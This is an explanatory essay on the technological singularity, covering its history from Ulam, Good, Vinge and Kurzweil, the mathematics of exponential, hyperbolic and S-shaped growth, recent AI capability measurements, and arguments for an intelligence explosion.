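# The technological singularity: claims that it has begun, and the dispute over whether it would enlighten or destabilise

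## What the word "singularity" means and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period at which machine intelligence drives change beyond human ability to foresee or direct it. Most versions of the idea involve both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is a machine that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Superintelligence, which most writers expect to come later, is a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Mathematicians and physicists used the word "singularity" before science-fiction writers and futurists adopted it in the 1980s. In 2025 and 2026, leaders of AI companies began to say that the technological singularity had started.

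The debate over the singularity involves two questions. The first is whether machine intelligence will push change past the point where people can foresee or steer it. The second is whether such an event would enlighten or destabilise. On the enlightenment reading, it would bring wider understanding, shared abundance and greater human unity. On the destabilisation reading, it would overturn political, economic or physical security faster than societies can adapt. Someone can be sure that the singularity is coming without knowing whether it would be good. Much of what the public hears about either question consists of technocratic claims, meaning claims about society's future whose authority rests on the speaker's technical expertise or position.

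### A point where the formula gives out

The function $1/x$ equals 1 at $x = 1$, 10 at $x = 0.1$ and 1,000 at $x = 0.001$. It grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero from the positive side, and falls without limit from the negative side. At $x = 0$ it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. Mathematicians call $x = 0$ a singularity of the function. The term refers to the formula failing at that point, not to anything odd about the number zero.

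In physics, a singularity is the centre of a black hole. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* explains that in theoretical models, gravity compresses the whole mass into an infinitesimal volume, and the calculated pull close to it goes to infinity. Most physicists take this infinity as a sign that the theory no longer gives usable answers there, and that a better one would give a finite number. A black hole also has an event horizon, the boundary from within which nothing, not even light, can escape. Writers on technology have borrowed both terms and sometimes confuse them.

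The word "singularity" can suggest a quantity that becomes infinite or a theory that stops working. The main writers on the technological singularity mean something close to the second, a date after which the present ways of forecasting human affairs no longer work.

### Von Neumann, by way of Ulam

The earliest known use of "singularity" for human history is one sentence in Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of a fellow mathematician, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Von Neumann, Ulam's friend of 25 years, had worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computing. Ulam writes that one of their conversations centred on the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which together seemed to point towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

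That sentence is the whole account, with no date, no mechanism and no mention of intelligent machines. It isn't clear which man came up with the phrase, because Ulam puts the preceding remark, about humanity perhaps losing its interest in science, in quotation marks as von Neumann's words, but not this one. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft of the obituary as "written in haste" and still uncorrected. The obituary is decent evidence that the two men discussed the idea, but poor evidence for the exact wording, let alone for a theory.

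"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. The function $1/x$ has a milder kind of singularity at zero, near which its values just get bigger and bigger. The function $e^{1/z}$, where $z$ is a complex number, has an essential singularity at zero. Within any circle around zero, however small, it comes as close as one likes to every possible value. Knowing that $z$ is near zero therefore tells you almost nothing about the function's value, which would make the term an apt image for a future nobody can foresee. Ulam doesn't say that von Neumann meant it this way, but on the next page he describes von Neumann's habit of forecasting from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where one knows it. Singularities obstruct such extensions, so this description makes the technical reading more likely, but only slightly.

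Part of the idea, that progress accelerates, was already in circulation. The science-fiction scholar Damien Broderick (2012) traces it to an essay the novelist Robert Heinlein published in the magazine *Galaxy* in 1952. Heinlein plotted what he called "the curve of human achievement" from 1900 to 1950 and drew four ways it might continue to 2000. One soon flattened, one slowed without quite stopping, and two kept rising.

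### Good's explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) supplied the cause that Ulam's sentence lacked. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is roughly what people now call superintelligence. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

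Good's loop, in which AI systems build better AI systems that build better ones in turn, is now called recursive self-improvement. The intelligence explosion is the rapid, accelerating growth in machine intelligence that the loop would cause.

Good was arguing for building an ultraintelligent machine, and did not present any of this as the end of foresight. His paper opens with the assertion that human survival depends on building one early. Taking an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, he suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he remarked that the value might be negative, since the human race might become redundant. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains the usual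 way. Good replied that at double the cost such a machine could probably be ultraintelligent, but he hardly argued for this and gave no calculation for the factor of two. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word to machine intelligence. By his own later account, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He had realised that if a human-equivalent machine ever arrived, the creative impetus would soon no longer come from people, and what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". He wrote this up in about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of the magazine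 *Omni*, a column he calls "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in a list of his nonfiction. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, he wrote, history reaches a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He concluded that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

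The fuller statement is an essay for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways that greater-than-human intelligence might come about:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

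Only the first is artificial intelligence as most people now picture it. Vinge suspected that the third route, which he classed as "intelligence amplification", might be easier, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans. He expected one of the four to succeed within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

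Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why things would then move so fast. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tried out in the real world. Humans can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals, and they could build still more intelligent successors in even less time. Vinge wrote that at that point we have to throw out our models.

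Vinge explained where he differed from von Neumann and Good. He thought von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress", which without superhuman minds would produce only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. Vinge did not count that as a singularity. Good had foreseen the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work. People would own some very powerful machines, but none would ever become aware.

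### Kurzweil's merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, defines the Singularity as "a future period" of technological change so fast and so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil changed the earlier idea by treating the Singularity as a period rather than a point. He based his forecast on long-run growth curves, whereas Vinge had relied mostly on the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. He also made people part of the change, describing the Singularity as the culmination of a merger between human thinking and its technology.

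Kurzweil also claims von Neumann as a forerunner, quoting Ulam's sentence as if it were von Neumann's own words. He takes it to mean that progress is exponential, multiplying by a constant factor in each period. But Ulam wrote only "accelerating", which also describes many kinds of growth that are not exponential.

Kurzweil defines a "singularitarian" as anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. The term is more useful when it refers to someone who thinks a singularity is likely and wants deliberate action to make it go well. Transhumanism is the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. The two ideas overlap heavily in Kurzweil's thinking, but a transhumanist may want a longer life and a better memory without expecting a singularity.

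Kurzweil (2024) is more specific about the event in the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, where he predicts that people will extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and puts the Singularity at around 2045. He says that the word is a metaphor and that he does not expect rates of change to become infinite. He chose it because people at their current level of intelligence cannot comprehend such a radical shift, but he says they will enhance their cognition quickly enough to adapt.

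That last clause abandons much of what Vinge meant. In the *Omni* column the world passes "far beyond our understanding". In Kurzweil's books people change too, so their understanding keeps up, and history appears to rupture only to humans who have declined enhancement. The New Republic's review *The Prophet* calls Kurzweil's Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". The criticism has some merit, because he wrote in 2005 that the transition was already in its early stages, so a reader could cite him to say either that it was under way two decades ago or that it is still two decades off.

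### Three theses under one name

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the most useful clarification of the term in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. He identified three schools of thought that use the word "singularity", and in each he separated a modest core claim from a strong one.

| Thesis | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
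| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make a future different in kind | Predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
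| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent quickly reaches superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky's example uses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose a forecaster expects smarter-than-human machines by mid-century but still uses the law to predict what computers will be like in 2099. She accepts the strong form of accelerating change. But she rejects the strong event horizon, which holds that humans cannot predict a world shaped by smarter minds. She also rejects the strong intelligence explosion, in which the new minds would do research at the speed of transistors and improve computers far faster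 than Moore's law predicts.

The claims are easier to classify than the people who make them. Yudkowsky places Vinge under the event horizon, and the *Omni* column fits there, but in his 1993 essay Vinge calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity, which is Good's thesis. Yudkowsky also rejected some other uses of the word. An old FAQ of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, had defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. He objected that this was only a definition, from which nothing follows. He was even more dismissive of the vague notion, picked up third-hand from newspapers, that some nerds expect something huge to happen and that this amounts to a "geek religion".

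Evidence for one of the three theses can be nearly useless for assessing another. Decades of falling computer prices bear directly on accelerating change but provide very little evidence about whether a machine that designs machines would set off a runaway process. A person could reject all of Kurzweil's curves and still agree with Good.

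## The argument from accelerating growth

Accelerating change is the thesis with the most data behind it, and the one on which Kurzweil built his forecast. The argument has three premises:

1. Technological progress has been speeding up for a long time.
2. It will probably go on speeding up for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, technology will become powerful enough to transform people's bodies, minds, economies and societies.

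The conclusion is that such a transformation is likely. Growth curves can support premise 1 directly and premise 2 by extrapolation. They are not evidence for or against premise 3, which is about what happens to people once a technology gets very good.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) offers a reason to believe both of the first two premises. He treats biological evolution and technology as one process, in which each stage produces more capable methods that the next stage uses, so the process speeds up. The first cells took billions of years to develop. During the Cambrian explosion, when many animal body plans appeared, major changes took tens of millions of years. Fire and sharp stone edges took tens of thousands. By 1000 AD, by his estimate, a major shift took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. He also argues that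 as a technology gets more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, so the growth rate itself rises.

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. The trend continued through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to continue the trend.

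Kurzweil then generalises from computing to all progress. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. A constant ten-year doubling gives about 14,800 years, and the rest presumably comes from his further assumption that the doubling speeds up too. The arithmetic is roughly right, but nobody has a way of measuring how much progress a year contains, whereas anyone can check how many calculations per second $1,000 buys. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for computing and a few other technologies that he charts, such as DNA sequencing, but it is closer to an impression for technology as a whole.

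### Three shapes of growth

"Accelerating" covers several kinds of growth, and only some of them have a singularity in the mathematical sense. Let $A$ be the amount of whatever is growing, and suppose that

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

where $k$ is a positive constant and $p$ sets how strongly the present amount feeds back into growth.

If $p = 1$, growth is exponential. The solution is $A = A_0e^{kt}$, where $A_0$ is the starting amount, and the doubling time is always $\ln 2/k$. An exponential curve has no singularity, because $e^{kt}$ is finite for every finite $t$. It has no other special date either. Moving the starting date only rescales the vertical axis, so an observer anywhere on the curve sees a flat past and a steep future. Kurzweil describes the Singularity as "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", but where an exponential starts to look vertical depends only on the scale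 of the axes.

If $p$ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. Collecting the $A$ terms on one side and integrating from the start gives

$$\frac{A_0^{1-p} - A^{1-p}}{p-1} = kt$$

Because $1-p$ is negative, $A^{1-p}$ shrinks to zero as $A$ grows without limit. The left side therefore never exceeds $A_0^{1-p}/(p-1)$, and $A$ becomes infinite at the finite time

$$t^* = \frac{A_0^{1-p}}{k(p-1)}$$

If $A_0 = 1$, $k = 0.5$ per year and $p = 1.5$, then $t^* = 1/(0.5 \times 0.5) = 4$ years and the solution is $A = 16/(4-t)^2$. The first doubling takes 1.17 years and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

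S-shaped, or logistic, growth adds a ceiling $L$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{L}\right), \qquad A = \frac{L}{1 + (L/A_0 - 1)e^{-kt}}$$

While $A$ is far below $L$, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest when $A$ reaches half the ceiling, then slows. With the same $A_0$ and $k$, and a ceiling of 100, the three curves compare as follows.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic ($p = 1.5$) | S-shaped ($L = 100$) |
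| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 4.48 | 16 | 4.33 |
| 3.9 | 7.03 | 1,600 | 6.63 |
| 4 | 7.39 | infinite | 6.95 |
| 10 | 148 | no value | 60 |
| 20 | 22,026 | no value | 99.6 |

After one year, all three curves are within 9% of each other. After four years, the exponential and the S-curve still differ by only about 6%, though the S-curve will level off at 100 and the exponential has no limit. An observer with slightly noisy data could not tell those two apart.

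Kurzweil's own model of computing is exponential at its core. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, which is the case $p = 1$. He then lets spending on computing grow exponentially as well. That produces a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The general formula he prints for it is a slip. It simplifies to a constant raised to a multiple of $t^2$, which is slower.) His fit to the twentieth-century machines is a true double exponential:

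$$10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(\text{year}-1900)/100}\, -\, 11}$$

calculations per second per $1,000. Its doubling time falls from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000. Even this curve is finite on every date, as Kurzweil accepts.

### The hyperbola in Kurzweil's chart

Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots a series of milestones from the formation of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA. Andrey Korotayev, who studies history on the largest scales, fitted equations to that series in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). The best fit is a hyperbola in which the rate of milestones is about 2 divided by the number of years left until 2029, so the formula becomes infinite in that year.

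Milestones follow a hyperbola when each gap between them is a fixed fraction of the one before, because such gaps add up to a finite total. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess finds the same effect when he takes Kurzweil's prose literally. Starting from the pace of 2000, the process doubles in fourteen years, then again in seven, "and so on", and Bess objects that this quickly becomes absurd. If every period is half the last, the series $14 + 7 + 3.5 + \dots$ comes to 28 years, so infinitely many doublings would be over by 2028.

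Kurzweil's stated exponential law therefore never reaches infinity, but his chart implies that the pace of change will become infinite within the decade. He can fairly reply that he never promised infinity, and that a hyperbola may describe the past without continuing to hold. But then the chart isn't evidence for the exponential law, and the dramatic countdown comes from a formula that he says he doesn't believe. Korotayev doesn't expect infinity in 2029 either. He interprets the date as an inflection point, after which the pace of change starts to slow.

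Attempts to predict a date for runaway progress are older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how in 1904 the American historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to propose a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal output that doubles at a steady rate grows exponentially but never becomes infinite, so the coal figures alone could not have given Adams his date.

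### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

The clearest test of a hyperbolic forecast concerns people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the formula

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

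where $t$ is the year. The population becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, 87% of the way through 2026.

Most animals compete for food and space, so their growth per head falls as numbers rise. Von Foerster and his co-authors suggested that people can join forces against nature because they can communicate, so their growth per head rises with numbers, and the model is a hyperbola for this reason. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms writes it as $dN/dt = a_0N^{1+k}$ with $k$ close to 1, which makes $p$ about 2 in the earlier notation. The curve matched two thousand years of population estimates with a typical error of about 7%. The exact day in the title was never serious, since the fitted date was uncertain by five and a half years either way.

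Working the formula out for the first day of each year gives these values, next to the real population in billions.

| Year | Formula | Real population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The formula's figure for 1960 was about 8% too low. Its figure for 2020 was more than three times the actual population, and for the start of 2026 it gives 205 billion people. In October 2026, Li, Gao and colleagues remarked in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that doomsday was a month away and the world population was still finite.

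Accounts differ on when the fit broke down. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* puts the end of hyperbolic growth in the mid-1960s, while *End of the world in 2026?* puts the data's departure from the curve around 2000. Both are right, because the growth rate stopped climbing in the 1960s, but the population was by then well above the curve, which took about three decades to catch up. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms reports that the population was still ahead in 1994. The forecast therefore looked excellent for some twenty-five years after the process behind it had changed.

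Population growth slowed mainly because birth rates fell, according to the Albanian fact-checking outlet Faktoje (2024). People chose to have fewer children even though they had not run out of food or room, and von Foerster's formula could not represent that choice because it made growth depend only on the number of people. *End of the world in 2026?* instead attributes the formula's failure to the missing assumption of finite resources. That is a fair criticism of any formula that goes to infinity, but it does not explain the slowdown. Von Foerster and his co-authors did not expect an infinite population, and used the result to argue for limiting families to about two children.

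A curve that fit the data well for a hundred generations thus failed when the mechanism changed. Premise 2 could fail in the same way, however smooth the curve behind it.

### S-curves, and who picks the milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, has argued against the singularity since 2005, when the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked him and four other editorial board members to review Kurzweil's book. His main objection is that natural growth follows S-curves. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply exponentially until they run short of food and space, and Modis thinks technological change will level off in the same way.

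Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* describes how Modis merged lists of major milestones in the history of the universe from thirteen sources, one of them his own, and fitted an S-curve whose steepest point fell around 1990. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2013) points out that if this is right, the baby boomers will have seen more change in their lives than anyone before or after them. He adds that an exponential curve would require more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century.

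Kurzweil had answered the general point in 2001, using the same rabbit example. He agrees that every particular technology follows an S-curve, including Moore's law. But he argues that when one method nears its limit, people find another, and the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. He says that the resources an evolutionary process uses are mostly its own earlier results and the variety of its surroundings, and that neither is close to running out. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit on computing, but does not expect anyone to approach it this century.

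Modis (2011), in *There will be no singularity*, replies that growth slows between successive S-curves while things reorganise themselves, mostly without deliberate human intervention. Kurzweil points to the same levelling-off in his own charts of communications technology, but he and Modis differ over how long the pauses last. In computing, the record favours Kurzweil, because the doubling times he reports got shorter across four changes of method. But four successful changes cannot establish that a replacement will always arrive in time, which premise 2 requires.

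The choice of milestones is a weaker part of the argument. Modis complains in *The Singularity Myth* that singularitarians neglect precise definitions, careful checking of data and estimates of uncertainty. The lists of milestones have all three faults. Suppose someone picks the same number of turning points from each tenfold stretch of the past: five from between a billion and a hundred million years ago, five from the next stretch, and so on up to living memory. The gaps between them will shrink in proportion to their age, and the plot will be a hyperbola that becomes infinite at about the time the list was drawn up. Someone who did this in 1900 would have found a singularity near 1900. People remember recent events in finer detail, so some of the acceleration in any such chart is probably an effect of memory. Pooling thirteen lists removes the quirks of individual authors but not a bias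 they all share.

Modis's own evidence has the same flaw. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he revisits his forecast after twenty years and reports that the exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which appeared, whereas his S-curve puts the next one around 2033. But he himself decides that nothing since 2000 qualifies, and someone who counted the smartphone, or machines that hold a conversation, would get a different result. Milestone lists are poor evidence for either side, and the computing data are much better.

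### From faster computers to a different world

Even if we grant the first two premises, premise 3 does not follow from the size of the numbers. On Kurzweil's own fit, the computing that $1,000 buys improved about 250-trillion-fold between 1900 and 2000. Life changed a great deal over that century, but the growth in computing did not make people unable to foresee or direct human affairs. Another trillion-fold improvement would matter in a new way only if it carried machines past some threshold.

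Kurzweil's threshold is the capacity of the human brain, which he estimates at $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. He also says that such hardware is necessary but not sufficient, because it still needs the software of intelligence, which he expected to come from reverse engineering the brain. The argument from acceleration therefore depends on a separate claim about machine intelligence. Direct measures of what AI systems can do now exist, and they are better evidence for that claim than the price of computing.

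### What current measures show

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In METR's January 2026 results, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

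Faster-than-exponential growth would make the doubling time shrink as the window gets more recent, but so would a single switch from a slower exponential to a faster one. The 89-day figure may also be too short. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute (for tasks that models complete 80% of the time) and the AI company Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

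METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours. In spring 2026, its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". Exponential and hyperbolic curves differ most at the high end, where METR can no longer measure reliably. The tasks are mostly in software, so a long time horizon does not show that a model could do long jobs in other fields.

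The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Its later estimate, with data to 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16 points a year.

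The index shows a step up in 2024 and then a nearly straight line. Hyperbolic growth would need the pace to keep rising, and on this measure it hasn't clearly done so. The comparison is rough because a point on the index isn't a fixed quantity of anything. A steady gain of 15 points a year could correspond to exponential growth in the length of tasks models can do, or to faster growth.

### How long an observer would have to wait

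Li and colleagues calculated how soon anyone could tell the difference. They applied the hyperbolic equation above to the quality of AI software in a world where AI does the research that improves it. If $p = 1.39$ and the current pace is equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the equation gives infinite quality after 16.65 months. They use these numbers as an illustration and say they are not forecasting.

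They replace the smooth curve with improvements that arrive at random times, because real progress comes in separate, irregular steps. Each improvement raises quality by a fixed percentage. Under steady exponential growth, the average wait for the next improvement stays the same, whereas under acceleration it gets shorter with each improvement. An observer records the waits and decides once, after a set number of improvements, whether growth is exponential or accelerating. The table shows how many improvements the observer needs to keep the chance of error at or below 5% in either case, and how long that takes if growth is accelerating.

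| Each improvement raises quality by | Improvements needed | Average wait (months) | Average time left before the formula becomes infinite (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (a tenfold jump) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The number of improvements an observer needs to see follows what they call a cube-root law. Let $\ell$ be the amount by which one improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. After $n$ improvements, the accumulated evidence is proportional to $\ell^2n^3$, so for small $\ell$ and a 5% error rate the observer needs roughly $3.19\,\ell^{-2/3}$ improvements. If $\ell$ is one-eighth as large, the observer needs four times as many. But small improvements also arrive much more often, so an observer who watches many small steps finds out sooner, with more than half of the expected time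 still left. If progress comes in doublings, the observer finds out with 0.85 to 2.8 months left in nine cases out of ten.

Knowing that growth is accelerating would not be enough to predict when it would become infinite. If each improvement is a doubling and every parameter is known, the 90% range for that date is 9.7 to 31.9 months after the start. As more improvements occur, the range narrows in months but stays just as wide in proportion to the time remaining.

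These results are optimistic because they assume an observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows the baseline rate and the size of the acceleration in advance. Li and colleagues calculate, but have not proved, that an observer who did not know the baseline rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight, no test with a fixed number of observations is reliable. Real observers see model releases and benchmark scores instead of improvements. At four months per doubling, METR's time-horizon record from the start of 2024 to spring 2026 covers about seven doublings, fewer than the nine the ideal observer needs if each improvement is a doubling. The comparison is loose because METR measures time horizons, whereas the model uses software quality. No one knows which row of the table applies either, because the size of an improvement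 has no direct counterpart in the data, as Li and colleagues admit.

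## The argument from machines that improve themselves

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not use growth curves, so it could be sound even if all of Kurzweil's forecasts failed. In brief, its steps are:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. It therefore far surpasses any person at designing machines.
3. It could design a better machine, which could do the same, and so on.

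Step 1 is a definition, and step 2 follows from it. The first round of step 3 also follows if people built the first ultraintelligent machine, because a machine that is better at design than any person can improve on people's best design, which is the machine itself.

The second round starts with a machine that another machine designed, so being better than people at design no longer guarantees an improvement. The second machine has to be a better designer than the first. Good assumed that it would be, and wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. He didn't estimate how much each round would gain or how long it would take. Most of the later debate is about his assumption and these missing estimates.

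### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), rebuilt the argument so that each step has its own premise. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

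1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, unless something prevents it. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades or years. An AI++ that arrived in 2200 would fit this conclusion, so the argument gives little support to anyone who expects a singularity this decade.

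Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. Both arguments support the claim that AI is possible more strongly than they support any prediction of when it will come.

Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers assumes an "extendible" method, meaning people can improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Programming seems to qualify, since all known software can be improved, as LessWrong's entry *Extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* points out. Copying a human brain into software less clearly qualifies, because a perfect copy would be only as intelligent as the original, though faster hardware would make it think faster.

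The amplification premise fills the gap in Good's third step. Chalmers supports it with a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 25th improvement brings intelligence to more than ten times its starting level. If instead the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, every machine still designs a better one, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. The amplification premise therefore requires that gains not shrink too fast, which is a factual claim about research that no definition of intelligence can settle.

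A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to design other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, an asteroid impact, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The argument is therefore compatible with a society that decides not to go ahead. Gains that shrink too fast are not a defeater, because they would mean that the ability itself was missing and the amplification premise was false.

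### When each generation takes less time

Chalmers's premises set only a loose limit on the speed of the process, since each step after the first may take decades. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had proposed a much faster process in 1985. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), describes his model, in which AI systems can do all the work needed to keep Moore's law going. Each time computers double in speed, these systems think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings occur within four years.

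Yudkowsky gave a very short version of the argument in 1996, in which computing speed doubles every two *subjective* years of work. Subjective time is time as the researchers experience it, so researchers who run twice as fast do two subjective years of work in one calendar year. Chalmers's version includes gains in intelligence as well as speed. If each machine takes two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four calendar years. He says the laws of physics would not allow this to go on indefinitely.

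Everything depends on the ratio between one generation's time and the next. If the first generation takes 2 years and each later one takes a fraction $q$ of the time before, the first $n$ generations take

$$2 + 2q + 2q^2 + \dots + 2q^{n-1} = \frac{2(1-q^n)}{1-q}$$

years. When $q$ is below 1, $q^n$ shrinks to nothing and the total approaches $2/(1-q)$. When $q$ is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

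| Ratio $q$ | First ten generations (years) | All generations (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 13.0 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 19.1 | 200 |
| 1 | 20 | never |
| 1.1 | 31.9 | never |

Solomonoff's figure of four years thus comes entirely from assuming that $q$ is one half. When $q$ is near 1, a small change in it can determine whether an explosion happens at all, and no one could tell from ten generations of slightly noisy data whether $q$ was 0.99 or 1.

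Setting $q = 0.5$ is generous because it assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research and that all of this research speeds up with the researchers. The eleventh generation would then take 17 hours. Someone would have to design, manufacture and install a new kind of chip in that time, but factories don't run faster just because the designers think faster.

### What a true singularity would need

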